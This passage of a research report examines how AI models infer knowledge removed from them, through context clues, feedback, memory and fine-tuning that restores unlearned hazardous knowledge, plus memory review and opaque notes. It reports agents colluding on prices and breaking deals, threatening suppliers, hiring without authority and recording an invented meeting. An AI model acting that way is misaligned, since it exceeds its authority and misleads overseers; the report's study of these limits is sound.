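The closest evidence on institutions comes from Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*. They had an agent answer questions using both a company's private documents and the web, then showed a second model only the agent's web searches. The second model recovered at least part of a private fact in 34 percent of runs. In one example, two searches concerned the growth of a grocery chain's online traffic in 2020, and a later search on another subject included the figure 15 percent. Together,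 the searches revealed that the traffic had grown by 15 percent. The test used only three companies, all fictional, and in part of it the second model also received the private questions. A series of requests to the pump assistant could still reveal a client's affairs in the same way, even if each request looked harmless.

Models also miss many implications. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, asked two models to list what a sentence implied. People agreed with most of the models' inferences but consistently added many more. The models were also more cautious than people about socially rich situations, where many clues about institutions would be.

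### Joining scattered hints

In these studies, the clues were in the model's context, but hints can also remain scattered through training data after a developer has removed every explicit statement of a fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and no document named the labeled city. When asked which city it was, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time, without writing out any reasoning.

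The model did much worse when it received up to 200 of the distances in its prompt instead, but the researchers did not allow it to reason in writing in that test either. Current models can usually reason in writing, and a few accurate distances are enough to locate a city by geometry. The training result matters more for a developer who fine-tunes the pump assistant on a customer's past projects. Removing the customer's name from every file might not prevent the model from learning who the customer is.

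But GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and its location, so the experiment only gave a known city a new label, which is easier than forming a new concept. In a harder test, the models had to infer that their training examples came from a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions. They beat the baseline but did poorly overall. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

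An existing arrangement of objects can also contain hints. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the idea that people have already shaped the places they live in to suit themselves. If a robot enters a room where people have been walking around an unbroken vase, it can infer that they care about the vase. Their algorithm looks for the preferences θ that make the present state s₀ most probable, adding up all the pasts that could have led to it:

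p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ).

In a simple simulated world, a robot with no assigned task saw apples in a basket near some trees and inferred that it should harvest more. In another case it failed, breaking a vase that stood far from any route a person would have taken, because the vase's survival there was no evidence that anybody cared about it.

Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic because the robot had an exact model of how its world worked and the researchers chose which features it considered. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced some of these assumptions with learned models and reproduced a simulated movement skill from a single state.

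A map of existing wells could reveal a rule in the same way. Suppose a district has 12 wells, all more than 50 meters from the river, although half the suitable sites are closer. If people had chosen sites at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. The assistant could reasonably infer that something keeps wells away from the river, and place the next one more than 50 meters away too. It could not tell from the map whether the reason was a law, flooding or dirty water. Without the concept of a law, it would probably settle on one of the physical explanations. In a district where nobody wanted a well near the river, the map would look the same with or without the law.

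### How far inference could go

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made an extreme claim about such inferences in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. He argues that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. In the story, a civilization with many people as able as Einstein receives pictures from another universe, one bit per second, and spends decades analyzing them. It works out much of that universe's physics from a handful of pictures. Later it studies the senders' psychology and persuades them to give it access to their internet.

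He accepts that one bit cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that repeated information adds nothing. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people achieve. A page of text contains thousands of bits, and choosing among 200 countries takes fewer than eight. Restricting the amount of information in a brief therefore provides little protection, unless the restriction is far more severe than ordinary engineering work allows.

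In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes the claim that a few frames of video would be enough. The first few frames rule out many possible worlds, but later ones mostly repeat what earlier ones showed. Many theories also fit the same few frames. For example, a constant downward pull might come from the ground or from an accelerating spaceship. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other, which would seem to count against Newton's theory for an observer who did not know about the Earth. Physicists had to build special equipment to measure the attraction between small objects, because a light breeze would overwhelm it, and even a far more intelligent observer would still need that measurement.

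Yudkowsky's limit also assumes infinite computing power and a search through every computable hypothesis. A real model searches far fewer hypotheses and mostly finds those its training has prepared it for. GPT-4 could infer that the commuter was in Melbourne because it had already learned about hook turns.

The strongest version of the claim is less plausible for institutions than for physics. The laws of physics are short and apply everywhere, whereas a council's choice between a spending limit of 10,000 and one of 12,000 might be arbitrary. A model can work out such a limit only from data that depends on it, such as a list of past orders whose amounts go up to just below 10,000.

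### Cleaning up a task before the model sees it

The simplest countermeasure is to remove names and metadata. Deleting a drawing's hidden properties takes little effort, although somebody has to keep track of which version is current. Masking names in the text has a limited effect. After Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, organizations, dates and numbers, GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55 percent accuracy, down from about 86 percent. The tool worked best where writers had stated the attribute directly and had much less effect on subtle clues.

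Wen and Li compared several ways of altering their interviews. They used 143 interviews that at least one model had identified, so the scores were high before any alteration.

| Change to the interview | Average identified by 12 model setups (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1 |
| Names and similar details masked | 62.0 |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9 |
| Identifying passages removed | 35.1 |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2 |

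The most effective changes would do the most damage to an engineering brief. A false voltage could burn out a motor, and cutting a passage that identifies the site may also remove the description of the water. False details did not always work, because some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

A developer could instead tell the model not to identify anyone. This reduced the average to 21.6 percent, but in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already returned it. Such an instruction affects what a model discloses more than what it finds out, so it does little to preserve an exclusion. It can also interfere with legitimate work. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, a similar instruction reduced Claude 4.5's rate of unrequested identifications from 77 to 7 percent and task completion from 97 to 92 percent. When users asked it to find a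 particular person, completion fell from 99 to 45 percent.

Rewriting the task in abstract form removes more information. The pump assistant might be asked only to find the impeller shape that needs the least power to raise 6 liters of water per second by 40 meters. This version omits the language, the client and the deadline, and an engineer can choose the motor's voltage separately.

The mains frequency is harder to leave out, because it sets the speed of a simple motor. A pump that runs at 60 hertz instead of 50 turns about 20 percent faster, which raises its flow by 20 percent, its pressure by 44 percent and its power demand by 73 percent. The engineer could ask for one design at each frequency and discard the wrong one, which hides the frequency but doubles the work. Altitude also affects the design if the pump lifts water by suction. The theoretical maximum lift is 10.3 meters at sea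 level but about 6.8 meters at an altitude of 3,400 meters.

Abstract tasks also leave out things that people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that explicit specifications are fragile for this reason. The most efficient impeller might be too noisy to run beside a school, or need a bearing that nobody in the district can replace. The engineer could require every repair to be possible with a certain set of 14 tools. This requirement protects the client's interests and reveals less than a description of the maintenance staff, but it still suggests that people with limited equipment will maintain the pump.

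Somebody has to do this rewriting and then check the finished design against everything the model was not told. A human translator needs to understand both the engineering and the client, and adds time and expense to every job. A program would be cheaper, but Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how a program could turn vague requests into correct specifications without modeling people. An ordinary language model could do much of this work today because it already has the knowledge that the pump assistant lacks. The combined system would know about institutions, though, and the developer would have to make sure the translating model passed on only the specification.

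The translator also has to consider what the assistant could learn from a series of tasks as a whole. Gurung and colleagues trained their agent to write less revealing searches, which reduced leaks from 34 to 6.5 percent of runs while its success rate rose from 48.7 to 58.1 percent. Also removing every name from the searches reduced leaks to 1.1 percent, but success fell to 52.6 percent. Even a careful translator will sometimes have to return a design and ask for a cheaper one, and the assistant will learn something about the client from that request.

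## Inferring institutions from feedback, outcomes and persistent memory

The pump assistant can learn little about a client from one request for a cheaper design, but it can infer a spending limit that nobody mentioned from thirty designs, some accepted and some rejected. After each proposal, it drops the explanations that the client's answer contradicts. It can then choose its next proposal to distinguish between the remaining explanations. The assistant can do this without any change to its weights, as long as the earlier answers are still in its context or in a memory file.

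### Finding a hidden spending limit

Suppose a manager approves any pump that costs no more than a fixed limit, which is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 1,000. The limit is $700, but the assistant does not know this. It proposes a pump for $500 and the manager accepts, so the limit is at least $500. The manager then rejects a pump for $750, accepts ones for $625 and $687, and rejects one for $718. After these five answers, only the 31 values from $687 to $717 remain. Each answer roughly halves the possibilities, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so ten answers are enough to find any limit in the range.

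Managers also misread quotes, or reject a pump for some unrelated reason. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer provides at most

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

Picking one limit out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97, bits. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, the assistant in theory needs at least about 19 answers. Simple methods need more. Halving the range ten times works only if all ten answers are right, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If the assistant tests each price three times and takes the majority answer, it uses 30 answers and succeeds 75 percent of the time. Testing each price five times takes 50 answers and raises the success rate to 92 percent. Repetition helps only if the errors are random, since a manager who dislikes a certain supplier will reject its pump every time.

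Ordinary work also produces less informative answers, because nobody designs pumps just to test a limit. If the assistant can predict with 95 percent confidence that the manager will accept, even an error-free answer provides only about 0.29 bits on average. If every pump costs around $400, the assistant learns only that the limit is no lower than that. But a manager who says the design is "over my limit of 700" provides all ten bits in one sentence.

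### Rules the assistant has not thought of

These calculations assume that the assistant already suspects a limit on cost. By Bayes' rule, its belief in a possible rule after seeing some answers is

P(rule | answers) ∝ P(answers | rule) × P(rule).

If the assistant never considers a rule, it in effect gives that rule a probability of zero, which no number of answers from the client can raise. Suppose pumps above $700 need a council vote, and the council meets every two months. The client accepts an $800 pump in March and rejects a similar one in April because no meeting is due. An assistant that considers only fixed price limits would treat one of these answers as an error. More answers would make it more confident in whichever limit fits best, although none is correct.

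A capable model that lacks a concept might still build the right rule from simpler ideas, but it would need more data. Suppose the assistant treats a rule as half as likely for every extra bit needed to describe it. A rule that takes 30 bits to describe then needs about 30 bits of evidence to offset its lower starting probability, which is 57 answers at the same error rate. A model that already has the idea of a council vote might need only 12 bits to describe the rule, and so only 23 answers. These description lengths are invented for illustration.

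The assistant might also learn a rule that predicts approvals well but doesn't explain them, such as that requests for expensive pumps are approved in the first week of every other month. This rule would work only until the council moved its meetings, whereas an assistant that had learned about the council could check its calendar.

Rarely enforced rules are especially hard to learn from outcomes. If inspectors find one illegal well in 50, the chance that 20 illegal wells lead to no penalty is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, so the assistant would probably see the same results from illegal wells as from legal ones.

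### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that measures how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, built a test of rule discovery called ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of small computer games with no instructions or stated goal. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers built the games from basic ideas only, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game has at least six levels, and the designers checked that a million random moves did not beat any level after the first.

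People can solve all the games. In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1 percent, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The new models also learn quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96 percent of levels, the model needed fewer moves than the median person who completed the level. On average, it needed 51.7 percent fewer moves per level.

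The games were designed to require no acquired knowledge, so removing institutions from the training data would probably leave much of this skill intact. But *ARC-AGI-3* argues that AI reasoning works well only in domains the model already knows and where it gets exact feedback. If so, a model without institutional knowledge would also be bad at inferring institutional rules. The later scores weaken this argument, at least for games, though practice on similar games may have raised them, as the foundation suspects happened with its earlier tests.

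But the games are much easier to learn from than a client. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic and their goals fixed. A player sees the result of each move at once and can often undo it, whereas a client may take weeks to reject a pump. The rules also combine only ideas the player should already have, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model could come up with something like a council vote.

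Learning from old permit decisions is closer to the part of CL-bench in which models must discover laws from data. Dou and colleagues found that ten models, all now old, solved 11.8 percent of these tasks on average, about six points less than when the documents stated the rules. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 percent of the tasks with experimental data but 16.8 percent of those with observational data. An assistant that can choose its proposals might likewise learn more than one that only reads an archive. The low scores may be partly due to the length of the inputs, which were the longest in the benchmark, averaging about 16,700 tokens.

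### Turning episodes into lasting knowledge

A model loses what it learns from outcomes when it loses its context, unless something preserves it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learns each game only through its context and its own files. The agent tests a guess with a short series of moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the context fills up. It used an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design choices together, so it is unclear how much the files contributed.

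Summarizing is another way to preserve what a model has learned. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), one setting kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarized old context instead of cutting it off. The Decoder reports that the model had scored 7.8 percent in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every move.

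Summaries lose detail, so Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model the complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that their method won the competition's prize for best paper.

A full record also lets a model revise its beliefs without new experience. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Retrodict, by Ryan Brown, that logs everything it sees and uses a guessed rule in play only if the rule accounts for the events already in the log. Checking ideas against a log would be especially useful with institutions, where new proposals are slow and expensive but old decisions are easy to reread. Suppose the pump assistant has logged 40 decisions that seemed partly random, and then a user mentions that the council votes every two months. The assistant can test this idea against all 40 decisions at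 once, including those it could not interpret when it logged them.

### Running a simulated vending machine

Longer trials have tested how well agents learn about suppliers and customers. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day to operate the machine, ordered stock by email and set prices. Its context held only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of storage.

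Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 at the end of its five runs. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. In its best run, Sonnet tracked the average sales of each product and noticed that it sold more on weekends. The researchers had built this pattern into the simulation without telling Sonnet about it, and the human player missed it.

The agents were much worse at understanding deliveries. A supplier gave an expected arrival date, and the goods sometimes arrived later that day. Many agents tried to stock the machine in the morning, found no goods and concluded that something had gone badly wrong. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. In another, Sonnet blamed the machine's location for its poor sales and looked into permits for a new location. The smaller Claude 3.5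 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had already arrived.

Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the delivery problem. Instead, the agents proposed explanations involving fraud, permits and lawsuits, which they knew about from training. An agent without those concepts could not have made these mistakes. Institutional knowledge lets a model consider more explanations, and some of the additional ones will be wrong.

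Agents did not always use their memory tools well. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but never read them again. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson let it see more history, but it is a small model, they tested each setting only five times, and newer models handle long contexts far better.

A harder version simulates a full year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and says the top models earned a small fraction of that. In a competitive version in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices once they learned they would compete. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price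 and soon sold below it. The models presumably knew about price agreements from training, but they could learn only from experience whether this competitor would keep one.

A good fixed rule can still beat an agent that learns as it goes. *AutoVend* (2026) gave agents 20 simulated machines in factories, offices and other places where demand differed. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that followed fixed restocking rules.

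### Shops and a café with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers. It quickly found suppliers of unusual items that customers requested, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It also learned what customers wanted. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others made similar requests, and the agent began to treat metal objects as a product line.

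The agent was less successful at learning from its mistakes. An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers worked at Anthropic. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

A second phase used newer models and added software for tracking customers, orders and purchase costs. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) counts procedures among the most effective changes, such as requiring the agent to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, but people rather than the agent had noticed the mistake and written the rule.

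People also had to point out some laws. A staff member proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to go ahead until someone mentioned that an American law from 1958 bans such contracts. After a report of theft, the shop agent offered an employee $10 an hour to work as a security guard. This was below California's minimum wage, and the agent had no authority to hire anyone. A short correction was enough each time because the agents already understood contracts, wages and laws. The outcome alone would not have taught them about the onion ban, since the customer wanted the contract.

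In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with people doing the physical work. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But about a month after opening, the café had made only $5,700 in sales and had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that none of the café's dishes used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explained that the agent forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context. It had trouble keeping track of its own café, even though its weights contained general knowledge of permits and suppliers.

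Newer models have had less time to learn in public. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. Other businesses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had only a few customers. One of them, a funeral program service, made two sales and lost $503. With so few sales, an agent gets almost no feedback on what customers want.

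Like the search agents, all these agents already knew about business and law, so the trials mainly measured how well they learned local facts, such as a weekend peak or a supplier's habits.

### Restricting memory

A developer can erase the assistant's memory after every session. If the assistant receives three answers per session, each wrong 10 percent of the time, it can gain at most about 1.6 bits about the manager's limit before each reset, enough to narrow 1,000 possible limits to roughly 330. But a reset does not erase the client's files. If the project folder contains rejected designs with their prices, the assistant can reread them and recover everything it had learned.

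A reset also erases useful lessons, such as which seal leaked. The café's repeated orders show what an agent loses when it forgets its past. Erasing memory only between clients would lose less. The assistant could still learn one client's habits, but could not compare 30 clients and notice that each has somebody who approves spending. An engineer could copy purely technical lessons into a shared library.

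Another option is to let the assistant record only certain values, such as flow, pressure and material, in a fixed format. This keeps out long descriptions of institutions, but simple rules can still fit. A form with five fields and 16 options per field can hold 20 bits, twice as many as the spending limit requires. If the form includes price and whether the client accepted the design, ten well-chosen records are enough to reconstruct the limit. Removing those fields would prevent this, but the assistant could then no longer learn which designs were too expensive.

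People could also review notes before the assistant may use them again, which can catch false memories as well as forbidden knowledge. During the first phase of Project Vend, the agent's notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. But review works only on memory that people can read. In ARC Prize's standard test setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. An alternative setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot see, and summarizes long conversations.

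| Model | Written notes only (%) | Reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The figures in the first two rows come from ARC Prize and the others from Faisal. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with written notes, 81.2 percent. Relying on notes also costs more, with GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort costing $26,098 with notes only and $17,332 with its reasoning preserved. At least in these games, a developer who requires readable memory would currently pay more for worse results.

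Written notes may be hard to understand too. GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for the games, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A reviewer who has watched the game can probably decode this. But if the pump assistant wrote "over 700: odd months, wk 1", a reviewer would have to know about the council's meetings to understand it.

### Limiting feedback

Developers can also limit the feedback the assistant gets on its proposals. Suppose it submits ten designs, each with an even chance of acceptance. Ten separate, error-free answers would provide ten bits of information. If the client instead reports only whether it accepted all ten, the answer will almost always be no, so it will provide only about 0.01 bits on average. The assistant could choose its designs to make the answer less predictable, but a single yes or no cannot provide more than one bit.

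Deliberate errors also slow learning. If 30 percent of answers are wrong, finding the spending limit takes at least 84 answers instead of 19. Delays may help too, because they make it harder to connect an outcome with its cause. In *Vending-Bench*, a delay of only a few hours confused several models, though all of them are now old.

All three methods restrict feedback that the assistant needs to improve its pumps. An engineer who hides the reason for a rejection may also hide that a bearing overheated, in which case the next design will have the same fault. A more selective approach is to return all test results but withhold the client's purchasing decisions. The engineer can then put the price limit in the specification without mentioning a manager, a council or a vote.

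## How much further training restores removed knowledge

Resetting the assistant's memory and limiting its feedback do not stop it from learning about institutions if its developer trains it further, because training changes the weights. A customer might pay for a version trained on its past project files, which would contain prices, approvals and disputes as well as designs. The effect of this training depends on how the developer excluded knowledge of institutions in the first place. Unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the weights but makes it harder to reach, so a little training may restore it. A model trained on filtered text never had the knowledge and would have to learn it from the new text.

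### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

A model can fail a closed-book test in either case. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore define removal through the weights. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, the training text would have given a different year, and the original weights would have come out slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights it leaves behind carry no trace of which year was true. In symbols,

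I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, Y for the true answer and I for mutual information.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, but Deeb and Roger propose a practical test. A researcher chooses facts that can't be guessed from one another, makes the model unlearn them all, then trains it on some and tests it on the rest. If the model answers correctly about the rest, it must have kept those facts, since the new text contains no clue to them. Training on unrelated text can reveal hidden knowledge for the same reason.

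A more direct check would compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls such retraining infeasible for modern language models, so most studies rely on indirect measures.

### What brings unlearned knowledge back

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights. They then retrained it on 628 of the unlearned facts and tested it on 157 others. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*. After retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88 percent as high as the original model given the same retraining. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gives a score of 25 percent. If the original scored 60 percent, an unlearned model scoring 88 percent as high would have regained about 79 percent of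 the original's advantage over guessing.

In one version of the experiment, the facts came from groups of school and university subjects that shared little information. Training on four groups restored knowledge of a fifth group. A developer who had removed knowledge of both law and economics from a model might therefore restore some of its knowledge of law by training it on economics.

Deeb and Roger also built a harder case, in which they hid some facts in a model but left it able to state similar ones. They first trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays of invented people. Then they trained only the second half to unlearn some of those birthdays, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83 percent.

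The results were different when a model learned birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning and then had them removed by unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three methods. So facts that a developer adds late, such as one customer's spending limit, may be easier to remove than what a model learned in its main training.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) wrote general passages that were only loosely related to 15 hazardous biology and computing questions and did not contain the answers. They trained unlearned models on these passages, then tested them on 70 open-ended questions, with another language model grading the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning and between 1.06 and 2.19 after it, depending on the method. Training on the passages raised the scores to between 4.97 and 6.2. This took at most 15 examples and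 eight training steps (updates of the weights), according to a comparison by O'Brien and colleagues.

A simpler experiment suggests why so little text is enough. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that ended at "Anthony", and it started producing "Mark" again too. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them. After this training, the model produced the pair every time if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23 percent of cases if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. Training on less closely related text restored the pair less often, in 20 percent of cases with lists of women's names and 9 percent with gibberish.

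Institutional concepts such as "permit" and "fee" often appear together in documents, so a model that had unlearned both might recover them through further training on text that mentions only one. The name of the office that approves wells in one district appears rarely, so the model may not recover it this way.

The versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned law or economics would probably regain that knowledge easily. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which the same model unlearned biology through the same method, RMU. Unlearning lowered its accuracy from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, and training on five samples of text that the model was meant to retain brought it back to 62.4 percent.

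### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues object that some relearning tests teach the model what they are meant to uncover. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark of invented authors. The model is older than the benchmark, so it could not have known these authors, yet its accuracy rose significantly on questions about others it had not been trained on. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model choose the right option, so a higher score after retraining does not prove that a model had hidden knowledge.

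How much knowledge appears to return also depends on how researchers score answers. Feng and colleagues found that retraining brought unlearned models back to about their original accuracy on biology when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Recovery was much weaker for some models when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. Similarly, Hu and colleagues could restore the performance of models unlearned with RMU on multiple-choice questions, but not their ability to complete sentences.

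These objections make the exact recovery rates uncertain, but they do not explain all of the recovery. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the invented birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2 percent on the ones they held out. They could not run this check on the historical dates, because their models had already learned those.

O'Brien and colleagues had one of their filtered models practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing those that their keyword list flagged. Its biology score rose only from 33.9 to 35.8 percent, so familiarity with the format adds little. This is only a partial check, because the practice would not have taught the model any patterns peculiar to the biology test. The main experiment by Hu and colleagues used open-ended answers, so the model had no answer options to exploit there either.

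### Filtered models after 305 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology by training them on the 24,453 papers that had defined the subject to be removed. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted throughout. The team estimates that these models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after training, such as circuit breaking.

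The models may still have learned something despite their resistance. The paper plots the final scores but doesn't list them, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The initial gap was modest, at eight or nine points on questions with the options shown. A stronger model could lose more through filtering, and might also learn faster from the papers.

The contrast was clearer when the team trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents a model from acquiring it.

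The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06 percent of what these models had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. For knowledge of institutions, that obstacle hardly exists, because statutes, court decisions and model contracts are public.

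Filtering may also work less well for tendencies than for facts. The team tested a smaller model, made by other researchers, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior than a model trained on unfiltered data. Some of what people know about institutions, such as treating a first price as an opening offer, may be more like a tendency than a fact.

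### Filtering tokens and confining knowledge

Removing individual tokens can make relearning slower than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* measured how much medical text different models needed before they predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder needed 13 times as many tokens as an unlearned model, while a model trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. This advantage of document filtering over unlearning is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found. Larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, and unlearning lost effectiveness faster than filtering as models grew.

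Developers can also let a model learn a subject but confine that knowledge to weights they later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Text labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they switched those weights off so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

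Researchers tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Biology made up about 137 million of the 3.7 billion tokens, or 3.7 percent. They then fine-tuned several versions until each predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did.

| How the model lost biology | Biology tokens needed to catch up | As a share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 9% |
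| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million | 62% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million | 67% |
| Confining biology and deleting it | 92 million | 67% |

Every version eventually caught up with the ordinary model. The filtered versions needed well over half as much biology text as the ordinary model was trained on, so they were learning most of the subject from scratch. The unlearned version needed less than a tenth of the ordinary model's amount.

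Confinement has an advantage when labels are unreliable. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Training on the unlabeled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved weights, even though nothing restricted its updates to them.

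A warranty clause that a filter misses in a pump manual is similar to the Spanish case, but the method might separate it less cleanly, because the clause shares most of its vocabulary with the instructions around it, while Spanish differs from English in almost every word. Learning everything else also took about 5 or 6 percent more compute with this method, and the team tested it only on very small models.

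### A pre-1931 model that repairs software

Talkie could write only trivial programs when it had just the examples in its prompt to learn from, but fine-tuning improved its programming. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm trained it on 100,000 records of software repair from the SWE-smith collection. *Training Data for Coding Assistants* explains that SWE-smith's makers introduced bugs into working programs, kept the bugs that made at least one test fail, and had language models fix them over several steps.

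The fine-tuned model then attempted 446 repair tasks from real Python projects. In five runs it solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 of them, an average of 4.48 percent. *talkie-web-coder*, by ricdomolm, describes the same kind of training on the model's web-trained twin, which solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks in three runs, an average of 5.75 percent. At face value, a model that started with almost no knowledge of computers reached nearly four-fifths of the solve rate of one that had already seen plenty of code.

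The comparison is imprecise. The standard deviation between runs is 0.69 points for the older model and 1.04 for the twin, and the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap. A rough 95 percent interval for the true difference runs from 0.8 points in favor of the older model to 3.4 points in favor of the twin. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, or with the twin solving over 70 percent more tasks.

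Both scores are also close to zero, so the test may be too hard to show a large difference in what the models know. Easier tasks might reveal one. It is unclear how many records were necessary, because ricdomolm does not report how either model did before this training or after less of it.

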